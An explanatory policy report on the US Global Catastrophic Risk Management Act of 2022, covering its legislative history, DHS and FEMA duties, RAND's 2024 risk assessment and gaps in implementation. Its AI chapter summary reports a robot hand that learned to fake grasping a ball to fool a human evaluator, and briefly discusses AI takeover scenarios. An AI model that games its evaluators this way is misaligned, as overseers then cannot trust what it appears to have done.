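# The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act: what DHS and FEMA have done since 2022

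## What Congress required in 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a United States federal law on disasters large enough to set back civilization or end humanity. It requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these risks and report on them to Congress. The agencies must also plan how to keep American civilians fed, sheltered and safe in a catastrophe, and test the plan in an exercise. Congress passed the Act as sections 7301 to 7309 of its annual defense law, Public Law 117-263, which President Joe Biden signed on 23 December 2022. Most of the Act is codified in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code.

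FEMA, which coordinates federal help in disasters, was once independent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress placed it inside the new DHS, narrowed its mission and moved many of its functions to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025*. Congress changed the law again in 2006, after criticism of the federal response to Hurricane Katrina. The FEMA Administrator therefore works under the Secretary but has their own emergency powers, and the Act divides its duties between the two.

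### What counts as a catastrophe

The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. It defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in ...". The U.S. Code lists severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies as examples of threats, whether the harm is intentional or accidental. The list does not name artificial intelligence.

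The threshold for a "catastrophic incident" is much lower. The term covers any natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption "in an area", whether or not it has a sustained national impact. Hurricane Katrina clearly qualifies. In 2005 it flooded most of New Orleans, killed more than a thousand people and caused a mass evacuation of the Gulf Coast, but it had no measurable effect on civilization as a whole.

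The assessment and the report to Congress cover global catastrophic and existential risk, while the civilian plan and the exercise cover catastrophic incidents. A nuclear war would fall under all four, but another hurricane like Katrina would fall under only the plan and the exercise.

### From the Senate bill to the defense law

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 4488 on 23 June 2022. It went to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which Peters chaired and on which Portman was the senior Republican. John Cornyn of Texas and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire joined them as cosponsors in August.

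The House did less. In July, Representative Mark Green of Tennessee proposed adding essentially the same text to the House defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022). Michael McCaul of Texas then introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8574, on 28 July. ProPublica's tracking page for that bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists no action after its referral to a subcommittee on 29 July.

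The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee gave its reasons for S. 4488 in about a page of the accompanying report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). It argued that catastrophes are unlikely and hard to foresee, but that their consequences are severe enough that the government should prepare better. It cited the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit, on weapons of mass destruction, catastrophic climate change and ecological collapse, and it named the abuse of artificial intelligence as a potential emerging risk. It also cited the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for US intelligence agencies, on how planning for improbable disasters can provide some resilience even where full preparation is difficult and expensive.

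After the committee vote, Portman said more bluntly in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* that COVID-19 had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared", and that "runaway uses" of artificial intelligence might be among them. Peters, in the same committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, focused more on keeping the country functioning and getting federal help to people in a disaster. Supporters outside Congress argued in an August opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022) that agencies handled each threat separately, with different priorities and resources, and that nobody had ever made a coordinated assessment of them all.

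Nobody published a figure for what the work would cost. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reported on 9 November 2022 that S. 4488 would not affect direct spending over ten years and would change revenue by at most $500,000. Direct spending covers only money that can be spent without an annual vote. The office did not estimate the cost of staff time, outside research or a national exercise, which would come out of the budgets that Congress votes on each year. The enacted sections do not authorize any money for the work.

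The largest change before enactment was the removal of an interagency committee. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the text of S. 4488, would have given the President 90 days from enactment to set up the committee. For a law signed on 23 December 2022, the deadline would have been 23 March 2023. A senior representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience would have co-chaired the committee. Its members would have included senior representatives of the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, and it would have helped the President write both the risk report and the civilian strategy.

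The bill still included the interagency committee on 28 September 2022, when Portman submitted it as an amendment to H.R. 7900, the defense bill then before the Senate (Congressional Record, 28 September 2022). On 11 October, Senator Jack Reed submitted a larger package on behalf of Peters and Portman. The version of the Act in that package omits the committee (Congressional Record, 11 October 2022). The October amendment includes no explanation for the change, so the reason is unknown.

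The Senate report can mislead on this point. It is dated 13 December 2022 but still describes the interagency committee, because it accompanied S. 4488 and not the defense bill, H.R. 7776. The legislative history in the U.S. Congress' *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) shows that the House had already agreed to the final text of H.R. 7776 on 8 December. The Senate accepted that text without further change between 13 and 15 December.

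Other provisions changed too, some in the Senate committee's August rewrite and others in October or in the final text.

| Provision | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Senate committee's text, August 2022 | Defense-bill amendment, 11 October 2022 | Enacted law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Official responsible for the risk report | President | President | Secretary | Secretary, in coordination with the FEMA Administrator |
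| Risk report repeats | No | Every 10 years | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| Items in the risk report | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Period for the forecast of rising or falling risk | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| Separate report on continuity of government | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Risk report unclassified, strategy public | Yes | Yes | No such rule | No such rule |
| Deadline for the civilian strategy | 1 year | None | None | None |
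| Leader of the exercise | DHS | DHS | DHS | FEMA Administrator |

The report on continuity of government would have examined whether federal plans to keep essential functions running could survive a global catastrophe. The Act also dropped the risk report's review of how well intelligence collection and early-warning systems work. It dropped the two rules on openness too, so it does not itself require the report to be unclassified or the strategy to be available to the public.

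The definitions also changed. Until October, global catastrophic risk included events that could "destroy" civilization, but the final text omits that word. The definition of a threat changed more. It once required significant harm to civilization at the global scale, the destruction of civilization, or human extinction. It now also includes anything that could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". That clause doesn't mention global scale, so, read literally, it could cover a threat to the American power grid alone.

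### The assessment and the statutory report

Section 7303 replaced the interagency committee with a requirement that the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They must do so with "senior designees" of the officials on a sixteen-entry list, which includes the national security adviser, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, and the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. The list omits the Director of National Intelligence, who would have had a representative on the interagency committee, and the chair of the Federal Reserve. The Secretary and the Administrator may add others.

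This coordination requirement is weaker than a committee would have been. The President would have had to create the committee by a fixed date, and Congress could have called its chairs to account. Section 7303 sets no date and creates no body with chairs. DHS could satisfy it with a round of meetings or a circulated draft.

The product of this work is the statutory report. Under section 7304 the Secretary must send it to four congressional committees: Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and Armed Services in the Senate, and Transportation and Infrastructure and Armed Services in the House. The House Committee on Homeland Security is not one of them. The U.S. Code lists nine things that each report must contain:

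1. expert estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences;
2. analyses of the most concerning individual threats, with the same separate estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible", and their uncertainties;
3. a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones;
4. technical assessments and lay explanations of the risks, including what drives their likelihood and consequences;
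5. an explanation of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risks, and how research, money or new powers could help;
6. a forecast of whether and why the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly in the next 10 years, in words and in numbers;
7. proposals for how the government could assess these risks better on a continuing basis;
8. recommendations for legislation to support such assessment, as appropriate;
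9. anything else the Secretary considers appropriate, in coordination with the Administrator and on the basis of the other agencies' input.

The first item, the estimate of total risk, is the hardest. The Secretary may leave out the probability of an individual threat if experts could not credibly produce one. The estimate of total risk has no such exception, although it would seem to depend on judgments about the individual threats. The fifth item lets the Secretary explain why a number is weak, but the Secretary must still supply one.

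The Secretary must also consult regularly with experts on each of the named kinds of threat while preparing the report. Earlier drafts specified that these experts should include people from universities, private companies and other nongovernmental organizations, but the enacted version leaves the choice open.

### The plan for civilians, the exercise and the final report

Section 7305 requires the Secretary to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, containing a strategy for the health, safety and general welfare of civilians in catastrophic incidents. Each existing plan sets out how federal agencies work together in one area of preparedness, such as response or recovery.

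The strategy centers on supplying basic needs, which the Act defines to include food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. It must also cover coordination with states, local and tribal governments, businesses and charities, along with agreements with allied countries for relief goods. Another part concerns what people can do for themselves, and calls for public alerts in periods of elevated threat, larger domestic supplies of critical goods, and information campaigns about the help that will be available. One stated aim is "non-reliance on government relief" during periods of heightened tension or after a catastrophe.

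The planning assumptions in the U.S. Code describe something far worse than the very bad hurricane that the definition of a catastrophic incident might suggest. Planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water. They must also assume that state and local governments are largely inoperable or as badly hit as everyone else, and that the emergency exceeds what ordinary disaster law can handle. The armed forces are assumed to be unable to help much, because they are fighting a war or the catastrophe has disabled them too. An annex that restated existing hurricane plans would not meet these conditions, which remove most of what federal disaster response normally relies on.

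Under section 7306, the FEMA Administrator must then lead an exercise to test the strategy as part of the national exercise program, which FEMA uses to test the country's preparedness plans. The June 2022 bill specified who should take part, including state, local and tribal governments and the owners of critical infrastructure. The enacted section does not specify participants or a scenario, so a discussion around a table might meet the requirement.

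Section 7307 requires the Secretary to recommend to Congress how to prepare the country to carry out the strategy, how to close gaps in readiness, and which new powers agencies might need. Section 7308 requires a final report to Congress that describes how DHS and FEMA developed the strategy and includes an after-action report on the exercise. The Secretary may include the recommendations in this report.

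Under Section 7309, the Act does not override the FEMA Administrator's existing emergency powers, and it gives the Secretary no new authority except to "coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. The Secretary therefore cannot cite the Act as grounds for ordering another department to hand over data or buy food. The exception does not mention the annex or the exercise, so DHS would have to carry those out under its existing powers.

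### When each duty falls due

The first statutory report was due by 23 December 2023, one year after the Act became law, and the next is due by 23 December 2033. In October 2024, the research organization RAND published a separate risk assessment that it wrote for DHS and FEMA.

The deadline for each planning duty depends on when the previous one was completed. For example, if DHS had added the annex on 1 March 2025 (a hypothetical date), FEMA would have had until 1 March 2026 to hold the exercise. The final report would then have been due within a year of the exercise, so by 15 November 2026 if FEMA held it on 15 November 2025, or by 1 March 2027 if it waited until the 1 March deadline.

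Section 7305 requires the Secretary to add the annex but sets no deadline for doing so. The one-year period for the exercise does not begin until the annex exists, and the one-year period for the final report cannot begin without an exercise. The recommendations have no deadline of their own. A smaller ambiguity is that the Secretary must add an annex to each operational plan, but the exercise period starts with "the annex", in the singular. If DHS adds the annexes at different times, it is unclear which one starts the period.

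The bill as Portman and Peters introduced it set a deadline for every step. The President would have had one year to send Congress the civilian strategy and another 90 days to issue a plan for carrying it out. The exercise would have been due within a year of that plan, and the final report within a year of the exercise. Counting from 23 December 2022, those deadlines would have fallen at the latest on 23 December 2023, 22 March 2024, 22 March 2025 and 22 March 2026. The Senate committee removed the first two deadlines in August 2022, when it recast the strategy as an annex to existing plans. Its report mentions "changes to the reporting and exercise requirements" but does not discuss the annex's missing deadline. As the law stands, FEMA's deadline for the exercise does not start to run until DHS has written the annex, which has no due date.

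## The risk assessment published in October 2024

RAND's study is the main public result of the Act's requirement to assess global catastrophic risk. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA requested it from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for DHS under contract. RAND announced the study in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline for the report.

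In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) described their task as helping DHS and FEMA meet the Act's initial requirements. They expected the analysis to inform FEMA's response to the Act, but noted that their results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. The Secretary could therefore draw on the RAND assessment, but it is not the Secretary's own report.

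It is unclear whether the Secretary also sent Congress a statutory report. Web searches turn up neither a separate report nor an announcement of one, but this is weak evidence that none was sent, because the Act does not require DHS to publish the report. The Secretary could have sent the four committees a separate document, or the RAND assessment with a cover letter. The Congressional Record's lists of reports received from agencies would be a better place to check. If the Secretary relied on the finished RAND assessment, the statutory report was at least ten months late.

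There is also little public evidence of the coordination that section 7303 requires. In their acknowledgments, Willis and colleagues thank staff of DHS and FEMA and one official from the Department of Health and Human Services, but they name nobody as representing the other departments on the Act's list. Those departments may well have taken part, because the acknowledgments also thank many people without naming them, and because DHS and FEMA, rather than Willis and colleagues, had the duty to coordinate.

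### How RAND assessed the risks

Willis and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not conduct their own survey of experts. On 11 September 2023 they searched academic databases for peer-reviewed articles in English published since January 2013, and added government and policy documents. One of the main searches produced 625 articles, including 251 on climate change, 88 on AI and only 16 on supervolcanoes. They used only unclassified, nonsensitive material, so the assessment excludes any classified intelligence on nuclear forces or biological weapons.

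The assessment covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues took the Act's phrase "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), and covered the latter under pandemics.

For each threat they considered four kinds of consequence:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude;
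- ecosystem instability, meaning damage to the natural systems that people depend on;
- societal instability, meaning disruption of economies and governments;
- reduced human capability, meaning a loss of such things as bodily health, social ties and control over one's surroundings.

The assessment includes the last three because an event could kill relatively few people and still bring society to a halt. It acknowledges that the fourth is the hardest to define, and it does not try to measure it precisely.

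The assessment also interprets "a setback to global civilization" broadly. It explains the phrase by quoting the Act's definition of a catastrophic incident, which needs only to affect "an area". As a result, it includes dangers well below the global threshold, such as asteroids that could destroy one city and hurricanes made worse by climate change. Assessing these dangers is useful to FEMA, which has to plan for catastrophic incidents anyway, but they are not global catastrophic risks as the Act defines them.

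Willis and colleagues also rated how well scientists understand what happens after a disaster. They had high confidence that people recover from events short of catastrophe, and medium confidence in what is known about recovery from catastrophes, because there are some historical examples. They had low confidence in what is known about how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilization, or whether humanity would recover.

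### What RAND found

Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk has been increasing overall and will probably increase further in the coming decade.

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Trend over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Good on regional effects, weaker on timing and global effects | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 m across: every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3,000 m: every 10 million years | Geologic record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
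| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; above 4°C, less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong on natural pandemics, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
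| AI | No overall figure | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Increasing |

An asteroid 30 meters across could devastate a city, one of 300 meters a country, and one of 3,000 meters the whole world. At these rates, the chance of an impact by an asteroid of the largest size over 30 years, the period the Act specifies, is about 3 in a million. The chance of a supereruption over the same period is about 0.2%.

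The risk from nuclear war is much harder to quantify. Willis and colleagues wrote that it could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. In their summary, they warned that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war could end humanity, but in their nuclear chapter they concluded that this is unlikely with existing or foreseeable arsenals. The chapter is the better guide because there they discuss how much fallout would be needed to cause extinction.

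The threats can also make each other worse. For example, a severe pandemic could raise the risk of war between countries, and a country weakened by war would be less able to help deflect an asteroid. Willis and colleagues identified three other factors that influence all six threats: the pace of technological change, weak international governance, and stalled progress in human development, which can make societies less stable.

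### The chapter on artificial intelligence

AI differs from the other five threats, such as an asteroid impact, because it has no physical effect of its own. According to Willis and colleagues, it mostly amplifies existing dangers. They describe two ways it could contribute to a catastrophe.

One is malicious use, since AI could give people information they need to build weapons or create weak points in systems that others rely on. In a 2022 experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues rewarded a drug-discovery AI for toxicity, and it designed new molecules for chemical weapons. Urbina's team thought others could easily repeat this with free software and public data. But making the molecules is a separate obstacle, so Willis and colleagues did not treat the design as equivalent to a weapon.

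The other is system failure, where AI influences important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. This often happens because developers train a system on an imperfect substitute for what they want. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot hand when a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grabbing it. Systems can also fail when they meet conditions unlike those in their training. Developers may not notice the errors or understand the cause, and retraining sometimes hides a fault without removing it.

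AI could contribute to a nuclear war if a faulty or hacked warning system convinced a leader that an attack was under way, or if a government trusted AI-guided sensors so much that it gambled on a first strike. Willis and colleagues considered these scenarios far more likely than an AI system setting off a nuclear weapon that no human meant to use. They also discussed AI failures in financial markets, power grids and water treatment, and argued that whether these became a global catastrophe would depend mostly on how fragile and interconnected those systems already were.

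The assessment found "inadequate evidence" that AI's effects on other dangers would cause a global catastrophe within the 30-year period it covered, and "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity in that time. It described scenarios of catastrophe after such a takeover as thought exercises.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence Willis and colleagues give for it. For the claim about a takeover within 30 years, they cite two works, one about AI consciousness and the other about whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. Neither is a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do by the 2050s. Elsewhere in the assessment, they warn that low confidence does not mean low probability.

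The surveys cited in the assessment are less reassuring. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The figure was 5% in a 2016 survey and 2% in a 2019 survey. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with AI expertise, estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. These estimates are opinions, and many of the 80 participants had studied existential risk, which may have made them more worried than other experts. Still, the estimates show that some informed people considered the danger large enough to plan for.

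Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, was more concerned about gradual damage. He compared AI to climate change and called it a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" at a RAND event described in RAND's March 2024 newsletter, *Is AI an Existential Risk?* The assessment allows for such a catastrophe, since it counts slow, widespread harm as a global catastrophic risk.

Willis and colleagues were inconsistent about the trend in AI risk. They wrote that the uncertainties make it difficult to determine changes over the next decade "with any confidence", but they listed the risk as "increasing" in a table on the same page and also described it as rising in the AI chapter. They probably meant that the risk is rising by an unknown amount, as they wrote a page later.

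The assessment also leaves AI out of its advice on response and recovery, on the grounds that the ways AI could cause a catastrophe are too uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with its own examples. If an AI failure shut down a power grid, people would need the same food, water and shelter as after any other long blackout, and FEMA could prepare for that without knowing the cause.

The chapter's evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and its examples of language models include GPT-4 and PaLM. AI systems have become far more capable since then. In September 2026, a center at RAND published a paper on US strategy for superintelligence. According to the paper's summary on RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* page, a growing number of experts believe superintelligent systems are possible.

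### The missing estimate of total risk

The Act requires the Secretary's report, but not RAND's work, to cover nine items. Comparing RAND's work with that list still shows how much the Secretary would have had to add.

| Required content | What the RAND assessment provides |
|---|---|
| 1. Total risk over 30 years | No estimate |
| 2. Most concerning threats | Six analyses, with numerical likelihoods for some |
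| 3. Comprehensive list of threats | Six threats only |
| 4. Technical and lay explanations | Yes |
| 5. Limits on assessment and how to overcome them | Yes, mainly through more research |
| 6. Ten-year forecast in words and numbers | Direction and reasons, but few numbers |
| 7. Better federal assessment in future | General proposals |
| 8. Legislation, as appropriate | None among the recommendations |
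| 9. Other matters | Ways to reduce each risk |

The list of threats would be easy to extend. For example, Willis and colleagues use severe solar storms, which could damage power grids, to illustrate how to manage a risk, but they do not assess how likely or harmful such storms are.

The most serious gap is the first item, the estimate of total risk. Willis and colleagues say that overall risk is rising, but they do not say how large it is, and they do not include the estimate in their list of the tasks from the Act that they took on. They give two main reasons for not focusing on probabilities.

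First, there is too little evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and the known ones happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand what drives extreme climate change. When data are lacking, researchers can use structured methods to ask experts for probabilities, but Willis and colleagues thought this would probably be inadequate for such new or poorly understood risks. They would have had low confidence in numbers from any source.

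Second, they argued that the threats are too different to compare with a single measure. The chance of an asteroid impact is estimated from astronomical observations, while the chance of a nuclear war depends on what a few leaders decide. Comparing the two as percentages would hide important differences. They preferred to describe how each disaster could unfold, so that planners could see where to intervene and test their plans against different scenarios.

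This is a reasonable way to prepare for disasters, and the Act allows it for individual threats but not for the total risk. The U.S. Code calls for "expert estimates" of the total, which can rest on judgment where good data are lacking. Low confidence would be a reason to give a wide range rather than omit the estimate.

Structured forecasts of some of these risks already exist, and Willis and colleagues cite several in their nuclear chapter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050. The specialists put it at 3.4% and the superforecasters at 0.83%. The researcher Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, or about 26% over 30 years if the rate stayed constant.

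These numbers partly support RAND's doubts. The two groups of forecasters differed by a factor of four, and Hellman's estimate is far higher than either group's, although it concerns a somewhat different event. The groups were even further apart on extinction from nuclear war by 2100, at 0.55% and 0.074%. Forecasters with a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not do as well on questions about 2050, and nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases.

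Even so, a rough total would be of some use to Congress. The forecasts of nuclear catastrophe by 2050 and Hellman's estimate for large-scale nuclear war are all higher than the 0.2% chance of a supereruption over 30 years, and thousands of times the chance of a very large asteroid impact. The total therefore depends mostly on nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and most disagreement about it is about those three risks. If DHS asked experts the same questions for each ten-yearly report, Congress could also see how much their estimates had risen or fallen. The Act's sixth item calls for this kind of forecast, in numbers as well as words.

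RAND's reasons justify making probabilities a small part of the assessment, but not omitting the total from the statutory report. The Secretary could have commissioned a separate expert forecast and combined it with RAND's work. It is unclear whether the Secretary did so, or sent a report at all.

### Recommendations and reception

Willis and colleagues made five recommendations, addressed to the United States and other countries:

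1. Use comprehensive risk assessments, covering all four kinds of consequence, in managing these risks.
2. Expand and coordinate federally funded research to reduce uncertainty and find better ways to manage the risks.
3. Develop plans and strategies where the evidence is good enough.
4. Expand international dialogue and cooperation.
5. Adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove, by testing strategies against a wide range of scenarios.

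None of the five recommendations names a responsible agency or sets a deadline. The third matters most to FEMA. Willis and colleagues thought existing national plans could handle well-understood regional disasters, such as small asteroid impacts, the local effects of an eruption, and stronger hurricanes. For less predictable threats, they favored measures that help in many disasters, including civil defense and stronger government capacity. But the Act does not make planning conditional on good evidence, so DHS could not use the third recommendation to justify waiting.

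In November 2024 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., in *Global Existential Risks*, called the assessment "an excellent starting point" and focused on its conclusions about climate change. He read it as identifying serious local and regional risks but no existential one. He quoted a passage in which Willis and colleagues considered another report's standard of catastrophe, the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people worldwide. They knew of no published study suggesting that climate change could kill that many people in a single event, and they thought that even a century of deaths would not reach that number.

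Pielke is right that the assessment does not treat climate change as an existential risk, but it is less reassuring about global catastrophe than he suggests. To show that the risks are local and regional, he cites a sentence that says only that any one mechanism "might not" cause a global catastrophe, which leaves open whether several together could. Willis and colleagues also list the risk from climate change as increasing and say that warming above 4°C could be catastrophic. The quarter-of-the-population standard counts only deaths, while their method also counts damage to ecosystems and societies.

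Pielke also called the study the US government's first assessment of global catastrophic risk, overlooking RAND's statement that the study may not reflect DHS's views. But Pielke saw the study's distance from government as a strength, and considered the National Climate Assessment too open to influence from political appointees and activists by comparison. Pielke recommended adding more threats and updating the assessment every year or two, instead of on the Act's ten-year schedule.

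## The civilian protection plan, the exercise and oversight

There is less public evidence of work on the Act's planning duties than on its assessment duty. Web searches under the Act's name turn up no annex and no exercise to test one, only the law, the bills behind it, older plans and general reports. DHS and FEMA may have done some of the work without publishing it.

### Planning for a long national blackout

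The annex has to explain how civilians would get food, water, shelter and medical care when the systems that normally deliver them have failed. Suppose a cyberattack damages so much of the grid that most of the country has no power for two months. Water utilities need electricity to treat and pump water, so taps run dry once backup generators run out of fuel. Filling stations can't pump fuel, so delivery trucks stop and supermarkets empty. Phone networks fail as their batteries run down, and hospitals ration diesel. The blackout disrupts all five sectors that the U.S. Code lists in the annex's planning assumptions.

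Ordinary disaster planning relies on functioning state and local governments. Emergency managers describe it as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). After a hurricane, a governor typically asks the President for a disaster declaration. FEMA then sends supplies, and state and local officials help decide where they go. Other states send crews, and the armed forces can provide helicopters and troops.

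The main federal plan for disasters, FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), follows this model. It allows federal agencies to act directly where the law permits, but mostly describes how they support other governments "at their request". The annex has to assume harsher conditions than this plan does.

| | FEMA's 2023 plan | The annex |
|---|---|---|
| State and local governments | Overstretched, but able to ask for help and set goals for recovery | As badly hit as everyone else, or largely inoperable |
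| Armed forces | Coordination with them will be necessary | Unable to help much |
| Infrastructure | Failures spread, and services recover at different times | Several levels offline or destroyed |

In the blackout, federal planners would therefore have to answer questions that they could normally leave to a state: whether hospitals, water plants or food warehouses get diesel first, who hands out food in a county whose officials nobody can reach, and how to tell people where to find it when their phones don't work. The annex must also identify the legal powers that federal agencies would use, which matters here because a governor who cannot communicate may be unable to request a declaration.

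Planners can still rely on businesses, charities, allied countries and any local officials who are at work. The U.S. Code also lists state National Guards among the partners, although in a major war the President might have called many of their troops into federal service.

Households would be on their own for longer than after a hurricane, so the annex's provisions on personal readiness would matter more. According to FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024), 51% of adults surveyed in 2023 believed they were prepared for a disaster, up from 42% in 2017. But many of them were probably thinking of a storm, and few households keep two months of food and water.

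### What DHS and FEMA have published

The 2023 plan covers response and recovery, two of the government's five areas of preparedness. Any plans for the other three (prevention, protection and mitigation) must also include the annex.

In the 2023 plan, FEMA lists seven annexes on functions such as logistics and communications, and five on particular kinds of incident: food and agriculture, biological, power outage, nuclear and radiological, and oil and chemical. None of the twelve is the annex that the Act requires. The power outage annex would be relevant to the blackout, but it covers only one kind of incident and is not a general strategy for protecting civilians.

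FEMA issued this edition only three months after the Act became law, so it is not surprising that it lacks the Act's annex. FEMA reviews the plan every four years and has committed to including changes in the law when it updates the plan. The next review is due in 2027, which would be an obvious time to add the annex if DHS has not already done so. FEMA allows classified annexes to the plan, so DHS could have written one that the public cannot see.

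The *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) is easy to confuse with the annex the Act requires, but it predates the Act by 14 years and cannot satisfy it. The 2008 document covers disasters in which state and local authorities cannot set up or maintain a command structure. DHS and FEMA would then coordinate the response until those authorities recovered. The government could also send less to each place when several were competing for the same supplies. The Act's section on the new annex is headed "Enhanced catastrophic incident annex", which suggests that Congress wanted to build on this earlier work.

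FEMA's general reports do not point to a new annex either. The foreword and executive summary of the 2024 preparedness report do not mention the Act, though FEMA warns there that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The executive summary of *Resilience Rising* (2025), FEMA's review of its work in 2024, highlights the national exercise program and new resilience guidance, but not the annex.

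Every two years, FEMA holds a National Level Exercise on preparedness for catastrophic events, which ends in a full-scale exercise with thousands of participants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024). But the Act requires an exercise that tests the strategy in the annex, so one that FEMA held before the annex existed would not count, however severe its scenario. If DHS added the annex just after a National Level Exercise, the next would come too late for the Act's one-year deadline, and FEMA would have to organize a separate exercise.

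| Duty | Due date | Public evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the risk assessment (section 7303) | None | RAND assessment, October 2024 | Partly documented; the role of other departments is unclear |
| Statutory report (section 7304) | 23 December 2023 | No separate report found | Unclear whether the Secretary sent one |
| Annex (section 7305) | None | None found; not in FEMA's March 2023 plan | No public record found; cannot be overdue |
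| Exercise (section 7306) | One year after the annex | None found | No public record found; not due unless the annex exists |
| Recommendations to Congress (section 7307) | None | None found | No public record found; cannot be overdue |
| Final report with after-action report (section 7308) | One year after the exercise | None found | No public record found; not due unless FEMA has held the exercise |

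If there is no annex, only the statutory report can be overdue. If DHS has added an annex without announcing it, other deadlines may also have passed.

Congress might not know either, because the Act does not require the Secretary to tell Congress when the annex is finished. The first document that must describe the annex is the final report, which could arrive two years later.

### Congressional and audit oversight

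The searches for the annex and the exercise found no hearing, letter or audit about the Act. This is weak evidence of a lack of oversight, because the searches were for the plan itself and committee staff often ask about late reports in private.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also audits DHS work unrelated to the Act. In *Department of Homeland Security*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Currie (2025) reported that DHS had not fully carried out 459 GAO recommendations. GAO had marked 37 recommendations as priorities in 2024, and DHS had since completed five of them. Currie's examples of priorities include cyber insurance, procurement and Secret Service training, but not the Act. In February 2025, GAO added federal disaster assistance to its list of high-risk government operations because disasters had become more frequent and expensive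 and federal help was fragmented.

GAO follows up on recommendations from its own audits, so it would have nothing to track on the Act unless it had examined the Act. An audit would probably be worth requesting, since Currie reported that DHS had implemented 84% of the recommendations GAO made four years earlier, compared with 70% across the government. GAO could also ask DHS whether a nonpublic annex exists, which outsiders cannot easily find out.

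Congress can also ask about the Act at hearings. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Beyond the Storm* lists FEMA's Administrator, Cameron Hamilton, as the only witness at a hearing on 19 November 2026 to assess the agency's readiness. The notice does not mention the Act, and this committee is not one of the four that receive the statutory report. News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026) reports that Hamilton said he hoped to make significant changes at FEMA but gave no details. Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Under Fire for Diverting Disaster Relief Workers to Immigration Policing* that administration officials were absent from a House hearing on FEMA reform in July.

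If a report is late, a congressional committee can write to the Secretary, hold a hearing, issue a subpoena or ask GAO to investigate. Congress can also withhold part of the department's budget until the report arrives, and senators can delay a nomination. The Senate Homeland Security Committee, which is entitled to the statutory report, questioned Hamilton about his nomination on 17 June 2026 and could have asked him then for a commitment on the Act.

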